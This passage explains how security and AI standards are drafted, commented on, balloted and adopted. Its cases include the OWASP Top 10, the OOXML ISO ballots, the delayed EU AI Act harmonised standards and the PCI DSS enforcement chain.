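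OWASP said in its release announcement that the 500-odd survey responses were enough to "safely claim consensus" on the two additions. This was not consensus in the formal sense, because the respondents were self-selected and nobody tried to resolve their disagreements. The list gained more from GitHub, where the editors closed more than 370 issues in public.

### Later editions and the lists for AI

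Later editions have still drawn eight entries from data and two from the survey. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the eighth and latest edition, used data on more than 2.8 million applications. Its leaders explain that test data show only the past, because it can take years to add tests for a new weakness to automated tools. They now rate exploitability and impact by averaging the scores in public vulnerability records, so they rely less on their own judgement.

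Software supply chain failures, such as a compromised library that many programs share, had the fewest occurrences in the 2025 data but came third because survey respondents voted for the category overwhelmingly. Respondents also kept the logging category on the list, though the leaders expect it always to be under-represented in the data. According to SecurityBrief US, project lead Brian Glas credited support from both the data and the survey for the one wholly new category, mishandling of exceptional conditions.

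Only 221 people answered the 2025 survey, according to *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, fewer than half the number in 2017. The data donors include Contrast Security, Veracode and other companies that sell security tools. Semgrep's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) describes insights from 127 million findings that the company shared. These companies know far more about weaknesses in real software than volunteers could learn, but a weakness that their tools can't detect will look rare.

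The OWASP Top 10 project took comments on its 2025 draft until 20 November, according to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*. After community feedback, the authors added a section outside the ten listed risks on trusting AI-generated code too readily. Tanya Janca, one of the lead authors, said openly that they had no data showing that such code is significantly riskier. Labelling the addition this way lets readers discount it.

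OWASP's AI lists rely much more on expert opinion than its web list does. Steve Wilson, then an executive at Contrast Security, started the Top 10 for large language model applications in 2023 and assembled more than 400 experts, according to SecurityInformed's *Contrast Security*. Team members wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. A separate list for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, followed in December 2025 with input from more than 100 experts. Neither list began with test data comparable to the web list's results from thousands of applications. Voting was a sensible way to start when few organisations had tested such systems, but voters can only rank threats they have already thought of.

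### An awareness document that people use as a standard

The web list has spread widely. Williams and Wichers wrote that PCI DSS, the US Federal Trade Commission and the Defense Information Systems Agency, among others, refer to it. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a common catalogue of software weaknesses, mapped its catalogue to the draft 2025 list. These references show that organisations claim to use the list, and a PCI DSS audit checks some of that use, but neither shows that applications became safer.

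Van der Stock cites cross-site request forgery, a trick that makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user never intended, as evidence that the Top 10 is effective. The leaders added it to the list in 2007, when he estimates nearly every application had the flaw, and by 2017 testers found it in about 5%. He also says no data on it existed in 2007, so the starting figure is a guess. Much of the fall came from programming frameworks that now include a defence. The Top 10 may have prompted the frameworks' makers to add it, but they might have done so anyway. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher interviewed by CyberScoop, saw the many entries that had stayed on the list since 2003 as a sign that each generation of programmers repeats the same mistakes.

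OWASP warns against using its Top 10 as a standard. *How to use the OWASP Top 10 as a standard* calls the list primarily an awareness document and, for coding or testing, "the bare minimum and just a starting point". The entries describe risks, many of which a single test cannot confirm or rule out. Most forms of testing cannot detect insecure design, and to judge logging an auditor has to interview staff and examine how they handled past incidents. OWASP therefore calls claims that a tool covers the whole Top 10 "simply untrue". It recommends its Application Security Verification Standard instead, which it wrote as requirements that a tester can verify. The security firm NVISO likewise advises clients against ordering a penetration test "according to the Top 10".

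People use the list anyway because it is short, free and famous. OWASP's lists for language models and agents could easily be used the same way, and a regulator who cites them should expect companies to treat the ten headings as all they need to cover.

### Whose comments change the text

Researchers measure the influence of comments by comparing a draft, the comments on it and the final version. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) did this for 40 rules from four US federal agencies that deal with labour and transport, using about 1,700 comments. Coders judged whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, and which way the final rule had moved. Final rules tended to shift in the direction business commenters wanted, and the effect grew with the share of comments that came from business. Other commenters had no comparable effect. Businesses sent more than half the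 comments, while public interest groups sent about 6%.

The result is worrying but doesn't prove that agencies favour business. Companies may send more useful information, such as what a safety measure costs, and an agency may have planned a change before companies asked for it. The rules studied were ordinary, averaging about 42 comments each, so the pattern may differ for famous disputes. In an earlier study of 11 rules, Marissa Golden (1998) found no undue business influence and concluded that agencies responded more readily when commenters agreed.

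Comments also come late, after a draft has been published. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 US rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry accounted for nearly all the recorded contacts with the agency before that point. A study that starts from the published draft misses any influence companies had earlier. The log for a frontier AI standard should therefore also cover meetings and messages from the drafting period.

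Some groups write to accounting standard-setters more than others. Jorissen and colleagues (2013) analysed about 7,400 letters sent to the International Accounting Standards Board and its predecessor between 1995 and 2007. More letters came from countries with a tradition of private standard-setting and good English. Giner and Arce (2012) read several hundred letters about the board's rule on share-based pay and found that companies and pay consultants led the opposition. The board still required companies to count such pay as an expense.

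The American board's fight over stock options, in which it retreated in 1994 and succeeded in 2004, is a useful comparison. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (1996) found that companies that lobbied against the first proposal tended to give their top executives more options than similar companies did. They found little support for the other explanations they tested, such as the cost of raising capital. The board received more than 14,000 letters on the second proposal, many of them form letters from opponents, but went ahead. The letters evidently influenced it less than the Senate's vote had ten years earlier.

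### One clause and three comments

Suppose an expert group writing a frontier AI safety standard publishes this draft clause: "The developer shall repeat the full dangerous-capability tests before releasing a new version of a model." A developer, an auditor and a civil-society group send comments, and the drafters answer them in a public log.

| From | Comment and proposed change | Disposition | Reason |
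|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | We release an update every two weeks, and the full tests take six. Limit the clause to major versions. | Accepted in part | The workload is a real problem, but developers decide what they call "major" and could exempt themselves. Short screening tests will show when full tests are due. |
| Auditor | I can't check this clause unless the developer keeps a list of versions. Require one, with dates and test results. | Accepted | Without a list, the auditor sees only the versions that the developer mentions. |
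| Civil-society group | Staff could use an untested model for months before its release. Cover internal use, and publish all test results. | Internal use accepted, full publication rejected | A model can do harm before release. Full results on biological weapons could help an attacker, so the auditor will get them and the public will get a summary. |

The developer found an error in the draft, but the fix it proposed would have favored the developer too much. The drafters could acknowledge the error and reject the fix because they had written down a reason for each decision.

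The revised clause requires screening tests before anyone uses a new version, inside or outside the company. If the score is more than five points above the previous version's, the developer must repeat the full tests. Because this requirement is new, the drafters open a second round of public comments.

In that round the auditor points out that ten updates, each raising the score by four points, would add 40 points without triggering the full tests. The drafters change the rule to compare each update with the last fully tested version, so the second four-point update, which brings the total rise to eight, triggers the tests. The civil-society group asks why the margin is five points. The drafters can show that repeated runs of an unchanged model differ by up to three points, so the margin must be above three. They can't show on technical grounds that five is safe enough, so they log the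 question as open and pass it to the body that sets the limits on risk.

### Signs of a sham

The timetable is the easiest thing to check. If comments close on a Friday and the committee votes on Monday, it cannot have considered 300 of them properly. An invitation to comment only on wording is also suspicious, unless earlier rounds were open to comments on anything, as OWASP's were before its Golden Master.

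The comment log is more revealing. In a sham process, the standards body may answer a technical objection with just "noted", or give dozens of different comments the same reply. It may publish the log only after approving the standard, or leave out commenters' affiliations, so that outsiders can't compare how companies and campaigners fared. Acceptance rates mean little unless the body counts technical comments separately, because accepting every spelling correction can produce a high rate.

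Boasting about the number of comments is another bad sign. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed repeal had generated 7.7 million. AI tools now let anyone write millions of comments that don't look alike.

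If the final text differs little from the draft, the drafters may have ignored the comments, or the draft may have been good. A reader can usually tell which by picking the five strongest objections in the comment log and checking whether each answer addresses the objection. Recusal rules should also cover these answers, so that no drafter decides on objections to a clause in which they have a stake.

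## Reaching a decision by ballot, appeal or shortcut

Once the drafters have answered the comments, the editors decide whether the text becomes a standard at the Center for Internet Security and OWASP. Formal bodies look for consensus and then hold a ballot, because a chair judging whether opposition counts as sustained may be wrong or have a stake in the answer. A ballot replaces that judgement with a vote count, so the result depends heavily on who may vote and on the counting rules.

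### How ISO, IEEE and CEN-CENELEC count votes

In these formulas, Y and N are the numbers of yes and no votes.

| Body | Who votes | A draft passes if |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Yₚ ÷ (Yₚ + Nₚ) ≥ 2/3 and N ÷ (Y + N) ≤ 1/4, where p marks the countries that take part in the committee |
| IEEE | People or organisations that joined the balloting group | R ÷ G ≥ 75%, A ÷ R < 30% and Y ÷ (Y + N) ≥ 75%, where G is the size of the group, R the number of ballots returned and A the number of abstentions |
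| CEN-CENELEC | National members | Y ÷ (Y + N) ≥ 55% and P_Y ÷ (P_Y + P_N) ≥ 65%, where P_Y and P_N are the populations of the countries voting yes and no |

ISO's two-thirds test covers only the committee's participating members, the countries that have signed up to do the work, while the one-quarter test covers every country that votes. Countries outside the committee can therefore block a text but cannot get one approved. ISO disregards a no vote that gives no technical reasons.

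IEEE's rule on returned ballots stops a handful of enthusiasts from approving a standard while everyone else ignores it, but a minority of the group can still approve one. In a group of 100, if 75 people return their ballots and 22 of them abstain, 40 yes votes out of the remaining 53 are enough. IEEE also sends unresolved objections back to all the voters with the drafters' replies, so that people can change their minds.

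CEN-CENELEC has 34 national members. If they all voted, a draft would need at least 19 yes votes (55%) from countries with at least 65% of the combined population. Germany, France and Türkiye have about 38% of that population, so those three could block a text that the other 31 supported. The 16 smallest countries have about 8% of the population, but they could also block a text because only 18 yes votes would remain. CEN-CENELEC normally ballots a text twice, at the public enquiry and again in a formal vote on the final version.

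None of the three bodies treats an abstention as opposition. A country that abstains because it doesn't understand a draft, or because its own committee cannot agree, makes it easier for the remaining countries to decide.

A national standards body that loses an ISO ballot can appeal. Companies and campaign groups have to persuade their national body to appeal for them. Appeals usually concern procedure or ISO's reputation, since the ballot is supposed to have settled the technical questions.

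### Two ballots on Microsoft's document format

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the format of .docx and .xlsx files. By 2006 some governments wanted to store documents only in formats defined by an open standard, and ISO had just approved a rival, the OpenDocument Format (ODF). Microsoft took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry standards body, which approved it in December 2006 and submitted it to the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. The submission followed a fast track that skipped the working group and committee stages, as the route SPDX later used did. National bodies had five months to study about 6,000 pages and vote.

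| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members, yes and no | 17 and 15 | 24 and 8 | |
| Yes share of participating members | 53% | 75% | at least 66.7% |
| All countries, yes and no | 51 and 18 | 61 and 10 | |
| No share of all countries | 26% | 14% | at most 25% |
| Abstentions | 18 | 16 | |

In September 2007 OOXML failed both tests. It would have passed the one-quarter test if one country had switched from no to yes, but the two-thirds test required five participating members to switch. Many of the no votes were requests for changes, because under the committee's rules a country that would approve an amended text was supposed to vote no and explain why.

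The countries sent 3,522 comments, many of them duplicates, and Ecma answered with about 1,000 proposed changes. Delegates from some 30 countries met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider them. Working eight hours a day, they would have had a little over two minutes for each change. They discussed a minority and settled most of the rest in one written vote, in which many delegations abstained. Countries then had 30 days to change their original votes, without a clean copy of the amended standard.

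Critics accused Microsoft of filling national committees with allies. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before its 2007 vote. A Microsoft employee had written to partners suggesting they would get marketing support in return. Microsoft acknowledged the message and called it a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. The steel companies had used much the same method against plastic conduit in 1980.

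Eleven countries became participating members of the joint committee in the months before the first ballot, and most of them voted yes. OOXML's opponents also lobbied, most prominently IBM. Many of the countries that joined the subcommittee on document formats never voted on its other projects, and several of those ballots later failed because too few participating members replied.

In Norway, the management of Standard Norge voted yes in 2008 although most of its expert committee wanted a no. The committee's chair asked ISO to disregard the vote, and 13 members later resigned. Norway's vote did not decide the outcome, because 23 of the 32 participating members, or 72%, would still have voted yes without it. Three participating members would have had to switch to bring the yes share below two-thirds. The critics may have been right about several committees, but they never showed that misconduct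 changed the result.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, complaining among other things that the Geneva meeting had voted on hundreds of changes without discussing them and that ISO had not distributed the final text on time. In August 2008 the technical management boards of ISO and IEC dismissed the appeals, which had too little support to go further. The dismissal convinced few of the objectors, because the boards also oversee the committees whose conduct was in question. That same month, government technology agencies from six countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela, declared that they would no longer assume an ISO standard was suitable for government use. ISO published the standard as ISO/IEC 29500 in November.

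### What the approval gave OOXML

Approval allowed Microsoft to bid for contracts that required an ISO format. It had less effect on ordinary use, because Office had been saving documents in OOXML by default since 2007, before either ballot. Massachusetts, whose earlier preference for OpenDocument had alarmed Microsoft, accepted the Ecma version in August 2007 without waiting for ISO.

Approval also did not make Microsoft's software follow the text the countries had wanted. They had split the standard into a Strict version for new documents and a Transitional version that kept old features for existing files. Office 2010 could read Strict files but saved new ones as Transitional. Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, publicly criticised Microsoft for this. Office 2013 added an option to save in the Strict version, but Transitional stayed the default.

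Governments did not have to accept OOXML either. In 2014 the British government chose OpenDocument for editable files that officials share with the public, although OOXML had won its ballot, had the same formal status (as ISO/IEC 29500) and had a larger market share. The government based its decision on whether people could open a document without buying a particular company's software.

### Europe's AI standards fall behind

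The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and wanted them by 30 April 2025. It replaced that request with an amended one in 2025. The requested standards cover risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. A company that follows a harmonised standard gains the presumption of conformity only for the legal duties that standard covers, so if a standard is missing, the company has no such presumption for the duties it would have covered.

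According to its later reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. In April, the month of the deadline, ETUC warned that delays "should however be anticipated" and expected drafts to go out for public enquiry one after another during the summer, but the first went out in the autumn.

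On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, stopped the AI committee, JTC 21, from registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through enquiry. At a meeting on 14–16 October they adopted a package intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional and temporary.

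Under the package, a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Separately, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote. They would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately.

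Within days, leaders of several of the standards projects wrote to ask for the consensus process to be reinstated. They argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025).

CEN-CENELEC replied that the enquiry stayed open to all national members and stakeholders. This is true and important, but it does not fully answer the complaint. A working group that receives a draft only for information can no longer decide what goes into it, and objecting to a finished text at the enquiry is harder than shaping an unfinished one. Skipping the formal vote also departed from the procedure that CEN and CENELEC described to the Ombudsman, in which preparing a European standard includes an enquiry followed by a formal vote.

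The decision also affected the project leaders, who lost control of their drafts. ETUC reported in November that the chair of JTC 21 had drawn up an implementation plan that was supposed to take the experts' concerns into account.

The Commission sided with the technical boards. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that month, which had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. If they were right, the drafting group could help only by making better use of the same few experts, because its members were already doing the work. ETUC wrote in December that the committee had also adopted strict time limits for resolving comments, and that the Commission had committed to checking every requested standard before it went to enquiry. Checking early reduces the risk that the Commission will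 reject a finished standard, but it adds another step before anyone outside the committee can vote.

### A unanimous draft that failed its ballot

The small group never handled prEN 18286, the draft on quality management. It sets out how a company that provides AI systems should organise itself to meet the AI Act, from assigning responsibilities to reporting serious incidents. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 could not be used for this because the Commission had found it unsuitable. The working group unanimously agreed the text of prEN 18286 on 14 October 2025, the first day of the technical boards' meeting.

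The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the draft failed. According to ETUC, too few countries voted in favour, those countries represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments.

The draft failed both tests, so more than 45% of the voting countries said no, and they had more than 35% of the combined population of the voting countries. Objections from only a few large countries could have defeated it on population alone, and objections from only small countries could have defeated it on the 55% test alone. The opposition was broad, and the working group either had not seen it coming or had not thought it serious enough to hold up the text.

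A group of experts can agree unanimously on a draft that many countries then reject, because different people vote on it. Many members of the national mirror committees first read the draft during the enquiry. They may include hospital administrators or software firms that would have to apply the text but never had time to help write it.

The shortcut may have made countries more likely to vote no. Normally, a country with serious but fixable objections can vote yes at the enquiry, send its comments and wait for the formal vote to see whether the drafters acted on them. Under the October package, enough yes votes could have led to immediate publication, with the comments left for a later edition, so a country that wanted changes in this edition had a good reason to vote no. This is an inference from the rules, since nobody has published the countries' reasons, but it would help explain why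 a draft its authors unanimously supported did so badly.

Another difficulty was that the draft referred to unfinished texts. It contained no normative references, so users did not have to follow any other document to comply. But its introduction referred readers to an annex of the unfinished risk management standard for more on fundamental rights, and one of its own annexes explained how it related to other harmonised standards. Countries were therefore voting on one part of a set of standards before they could judge the rest.

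After the enquiry, the project editor proposed an answer to every comment. People who disagreed could ask for reconsideration, so a five-day meeting in London in early March could concentrate on those requests. Taking all 1,288 comments in turn would have left less than two minutes for each, about the same as in Geneva in 2008.

The standard then passed by the ordinary route, a formal approval vote that the October package would have skipped if the enquiry had succeeded. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the vote closed on 11 June 2026, 20 weeks after the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. It became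 applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

Outsiders can see little of what the extra months achieved, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the comments or the answers to them. The published record does show some changes. The draft's scope statement covered organisations that provide AI systems, and the final one adds that the standard is mainly for those that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. The draft's French title called the AI Act a *loi* (law), which the final title corrects to *règlement*, the term for an EU regulation. A working group drafting in English could easily miss that error, which a French-speaking lawyer would notice at once.

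CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation and contributed to the text from the start, welcomed the approval as a step towards stronger protection. CEN-CENELEC went further in its own announcement, saying that the standard "changes everything", but the standard's legal effect is narrower. It supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and a company that follows it still has to show by other means that a particular system is accurate, secure and open to human control.

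### The drafts that the small group was to finish

CEN and CENELEC did not name the six delayed drafts when they announced the drafting group, but none of the likely candidates had been published by July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards, lists only one published standard from the AI Act request at that date, the one on quality management. The others were still under development.

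| Subject | Position in winter 2025–26 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Failed its enquiry in January | Published |
| Risk management | Draft finished in December, after more than 400 requests for reconsideration, and sent to the Commission | Under development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | One draft, with an enquiry planned for 23 January | Three separate drafts, all under development |
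| Cybersecurity | Under comprehensive redrafting after the Commission's review | Under development |
| Bias, and quality of datasets | Two drafts, due to reach the Commission by 15 June | Under development |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned for February | Under development |

The only standard published by then had gone through a full working group, a failed enquiry and a formal vote. Nine months after the technical boards asked for the drafting group, it had not put the work back on schedule. The comparison doesn't prove that the usual procedure is faster, because the boards chose the six drafts for being the furthest behind.

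Part of the delay had causes other than the voting rules. The Commission sent the cybersecurity draft back for rewriting after its own review, and it had held the logging, transparency and oversight draft since January. The risk management group had postponed a catalogue of risks until 2026 so that it could finish sooner. This saved time but made the standard less useful to small companies, which would have gained the most from a ready-made list.

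### The law waits for the standards

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them until standards and other support were ready, but set latest dates by which they would apply regardless. Without those dates, anyone who could slow down the standards committee could have postponed the duties. Simcoe's study of internet standards suggests that participants with money at stake slow committees down even without that incentive.

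The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council of member states followed on 29 June, five weeks before the duties were due to begin (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the delayed preparation of standards among the reasons for changing that date, along with the late establishment of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The date might therefore have changed even if the standards had been ready on time.

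The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, was delayed by 16 months to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026.

The delay gave companies more time but did not lower the cost of compliance. Mills cites a Commission estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. Firms that prepared early for the August 2026 deadline spent that money 16 months before their competitors had to. People treated unfairly by a hiring or policing system lost 16 months of the Act's protection, and they have no vote in a standards ballot.

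The AI Act allows the Commission to fill the gap itself by adopting common specifications, which need no approval from CEN or CENELEC. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it does not give a company the presumption of conformity.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, covering deadlines, common specifications and specifications from outside the recognised European bodies. Each of these would address a different weakness in the AI case. A deadline alone would have changed little, because the AI request already had one and CEN and CENELEC missed it. A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence, such as the Commission starting work on its own text.

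Making common specifications easier to use would supply that threat. But it would also move the decision from a ballot of 34 national members to a procedure in which the Commission both drafts the text and judges whether it is adequate, whereas now it checks text that others have written. After the Commission cites a harmonised standard, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A rule that made common specifications easier to use would need at least as strong a right to object.

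Accepting outside specifications could save the most time where people already use the text, as software companies did with SPDX. Open-source projects would gain a route to legal recognition without surrendering their drafts to a formal committee. Small firms could lose, because a publicly funded organisation speaks for them in CEN-CENELEC, whereas they may have to pay for a seat in an outside consortium. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, calls inclusiveness essential to legitimate standardisation. It asks for funding and simpler access to help more small firms take part, and for clearer governance of technical committees. Outside bodies would have to meet the same conditions, or companies could avoid them by taking their drafts there.

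### The price of haste and the price of agreement

OOXML's fast track produced a standard in less than two years, but it did damage, mainly to ISO. Countries voted on changes they had not discussed, in a text they had not seen, and the appeals then went to boards that had little wish to reopen the matter. ISO kept to its voting thresholds but still lost the confidence of several governments, because meeting the thresholds did not prove that the voters had understood the document or that their national committees had been independent.

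The European shortcut reduced trust before it had produced a standard. It also put more weight on the enquiry, which could now be the last vote, and the first draft balloted under that rule failed. The extra 20 weeks for prEN 18286 were a modest delay for a text that national members would accept. A much longer delay came from the years in which the committee had no mature drafts to vote on, and no voting rule could have shortened it.

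A drafting group can find out whether its members agree, but not whether a hospital in Portugal can apply the text, whether the French version makes legal sense or whether half of Europe would prefer no standard to this one. A ballot in which voters give reasons can answer some of those questions. Ballots are worst at showing how strongly people object and whether they have read the draft, so the comments are often more informative than the vote count.

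The quickest safe way to set a frontier AI standard may be to let the expert text take effect temporarily before the ballot. A small group could publish requirements that expire after 12 months, and national members could vote on them during that time. If the vote failed, the group would have several months to answer the objections, and developers would still have rules to follow in the meantime. The standards body would have to fix the list of eligible voters before it published the draft, so that nobody could join just to swing the result, and it would have to publish each country's vote and reasons. It would also need a rule against renewing a rejected text unchanged, or the experts could publish it again every year.

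## Getting the standard adopted

Approval alone does not make anyone follow a standard. ISO members voted to approve OOXML, but the British government still chose a rival format. Companies usually comply because someone they depend on can penalize them if they don't. The table lists the common forms of pressure.

| Lever | Who applies it | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A company whose network or product others need | Charges under the contract, and eventually loss of access |
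| Law | Legislators, regulators and courts | Penalties, or a weaker defence in a lawsuit |
| Procurement | Governments and other large buyers | The right to bid |
| Insurance | Insurers | A higher premium, no cover, or a rejected claim |
| Customer demand | Mostly business customers | Lost sales, or a separate security questionnaire from every customer |
| Citation by another standard | The drafters of that standard | Failing the other standard too |

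Requiring a standard by contract is often the quickest way to get it adopted, because no legislature has to agree. This works only for a company that controls something the others cannot do without. Law applies to everyone, and it can reward compliance, as the EU does with the presumption of conformity, as well as punish refusal.

Buyers and insurers have less power because a company can find others. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers for some contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic computer security. A supplier that refuses loses only those contracts. Insurers ask applicants about their security but often check the answers only after a loss. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware, because the company had misstated its use of multi-factor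 authentication. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

Business customers usually ask suppliers for a recognised security report, such as the SOC 2 report that accountants issue on software companies. Citation also spreads a standard to people who may never have chosen it. PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, cites the Center for Internet Security (CIS) Benchmarks, so a shop may apply one, with the help of CIS's tools, mainly to pass its card assessment. CIS also helps to advise the body that writes PCI DSS (Center for Internet Security, *CIS Re-Elected to the PCI Security Standards Council Board of Advisors*, 2025).

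### The card companies' council

PCI DSS relies mainly on contracts for its adoption. In the early 2000s the large card companies each ran their own security programme, so a shop that accepted several brands faced several sets of rules. Visa led the work on a common standard, and version 1.0 appeared in 2004 (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020, *Compliance Cautions*). In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard, which the brands themselves enforce. The five brands own the Council equally, and each makes PCI DSS part of its own compliance programme (PCI Security Standards Council, *Founding Members*).

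An executive committee sets the Council's policy. The PCI Security Standards Council's *About Us* says that the committee's members represent the founders and a class of later "strategic members". Banks, shops and technology companies can join as participating organisations, and nearly 800 have done so. A Board of Advisors represents them and votes on new standards and major revisions before release. The Council's *Board of Advisors* lists the possible votes (yes, no and abstain) but does not give the threshold for approval or explain what happens if the Board votes no.

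The Board has 64 seats. Participating organisations elect 26 members, the Council appoints 12, and up to 26 seats go to "principal" members. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Principal Participating Organization* lists annual fees for principal members from $20,000 for companies with revenue below $100 million to $50,000 for those above $1 billion. An ordinary member in a rich country pays $4,000, according to the Council's *Associate Participating Organization*. Principal members can also comment on standards during drafting, before the wider membership sees them.

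Merchants, the businesses that accept cards, now have four of the 26 elected seats, down from six of 18 on the 2021–2022 Board. They can also hold principal, appointed or "multi-category" seats, and the members the PCI Security Standards Council (2025) announced include Amazon, Costco, Target and Walmart. A family restaurant has to follow the same standard but is unlikely to pay $4,000 a year to vote in the elections.

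The PCI Security Standards Council takes comments more seriously than its ownership might suggest. Its *Request for Comment (RFC) Process Guide* (2021) requires at least two 30-day comment rounds for a new standard or major revision, with 14 days' notice. The Council records what it did with each comment and gives participants a list of every comment, the company that sent it and the answer. Commenters must be eligible stakeholders and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public sees neither the drafts nor the answers. The guide offers no appeal, and a committee of brand representatives and Council staff can approve exceptions to the process.

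The Council would do well on ANSI's due process requirement to consider comments, but badly on those for openness, balance and appeals. Shops also cannot ignore a rule they dislike, whereas CIS's users can.

### The move to version 4

Version 4.0 took more than two years from first draft to publication, even though a few companies own the body that writes the standard. The Council asked for comments on a first draft in late 2019 and on a second in autumn 2020, and published the standard in March 2022. Laszig (2022) reports that the Council's staff read all 7,000 submissions, and that the requirement on passwords and authentication drew the most.

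According to Verizon (2023), version 4.0 contained 64 new requirements. Companies could keep using the old version until 31 March 2024. Thirteen of the new requirements applied as soon as a company switched, and the other 51 became mandatory on 31 March 2025, more than five years after the first comment round. Merchants needed some of that time to buy and install equipment. Version 4.0 also let a company meet many requirements in its own way if it could show an assessor that its method achieved the same objective.

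Corrections moved faster because fewer people took part. The PCI Security Standards Council consulted only the Board, a group of assessors and the principal members on a limited revision that added no requirements, according to its *Limited Revision Planned for PCI DSS v4.0*. That round closed in January 2024, and version 4.0.1 followed in June. In mid-2026 the Council began work on the next version and invited suggestions on AI, among other things, in its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) v4.0.1*.

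One of the new requirements raises the conflict-of-interest question that got the 2017 draft of the OWASP Top 10 rejected. Web shops must now list and authorise the scripts, small programs often supplied by other companies, that run on their payment pages. The requirement addresses a real danger, since criminals have used such scripts to copy card numbers as customers type them. But Source Defense and Jscrambler, which sell tools for controlling these scripts, both sit on the 2025–2027 Board. The Council chose that Board three years after it published the requirement, so the companies could not have used those seats to shape it, though they can vote on any major revision during their term.

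### From card brand to bank to shop

A card payment involves two banks. The issuer gives the customer the card, and the acquirer handles the merchant's card payments and pays the money into the merchant's account. The card brand's network connects the two banks. A merchant usually has no contract with Visa, but its acquirer does, and Visa's rules oblige the acquirer to make its merchants comply. The acquirer writes that duty into the merchant's contract, along with the merchant's promise to repay anything the brand charges the acquirer because of the merchant.

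How much a merchant must prove depends on its size. These are Visa's levels, and the other brands' are similar.

| Level | Visa transactions a year | Usual proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Yearly on-site assessment and quarterly scans |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire and quarterly scans |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire and quarterly scans |
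| 4 | Everyone else | Whatever the acquirer asks for, normally a questionnaire and any scans that apply |

The Council approves the companies that check merchants' compliance. Qualified Security Assessors visit large merchants, inspect their systems and interview staff. Approved Scanning Vendors test merchants' internet-facing systems remotely for known weaknesses. Merchants choose and pay these companies, and send the results to their acquirers.

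Suppose an online shop sells $15 million of clothing a year in 300,000 card payments of $50 each. Visa cards account for 180,000 of those payments, which puts the shop at Level 3. Because it stores customers' card numbers on its own computers, it must answer the longest questionnaire. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) counted 340 questions in the version for merchants and found that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of them, so the acquirer has to trust the shop on the other 309.

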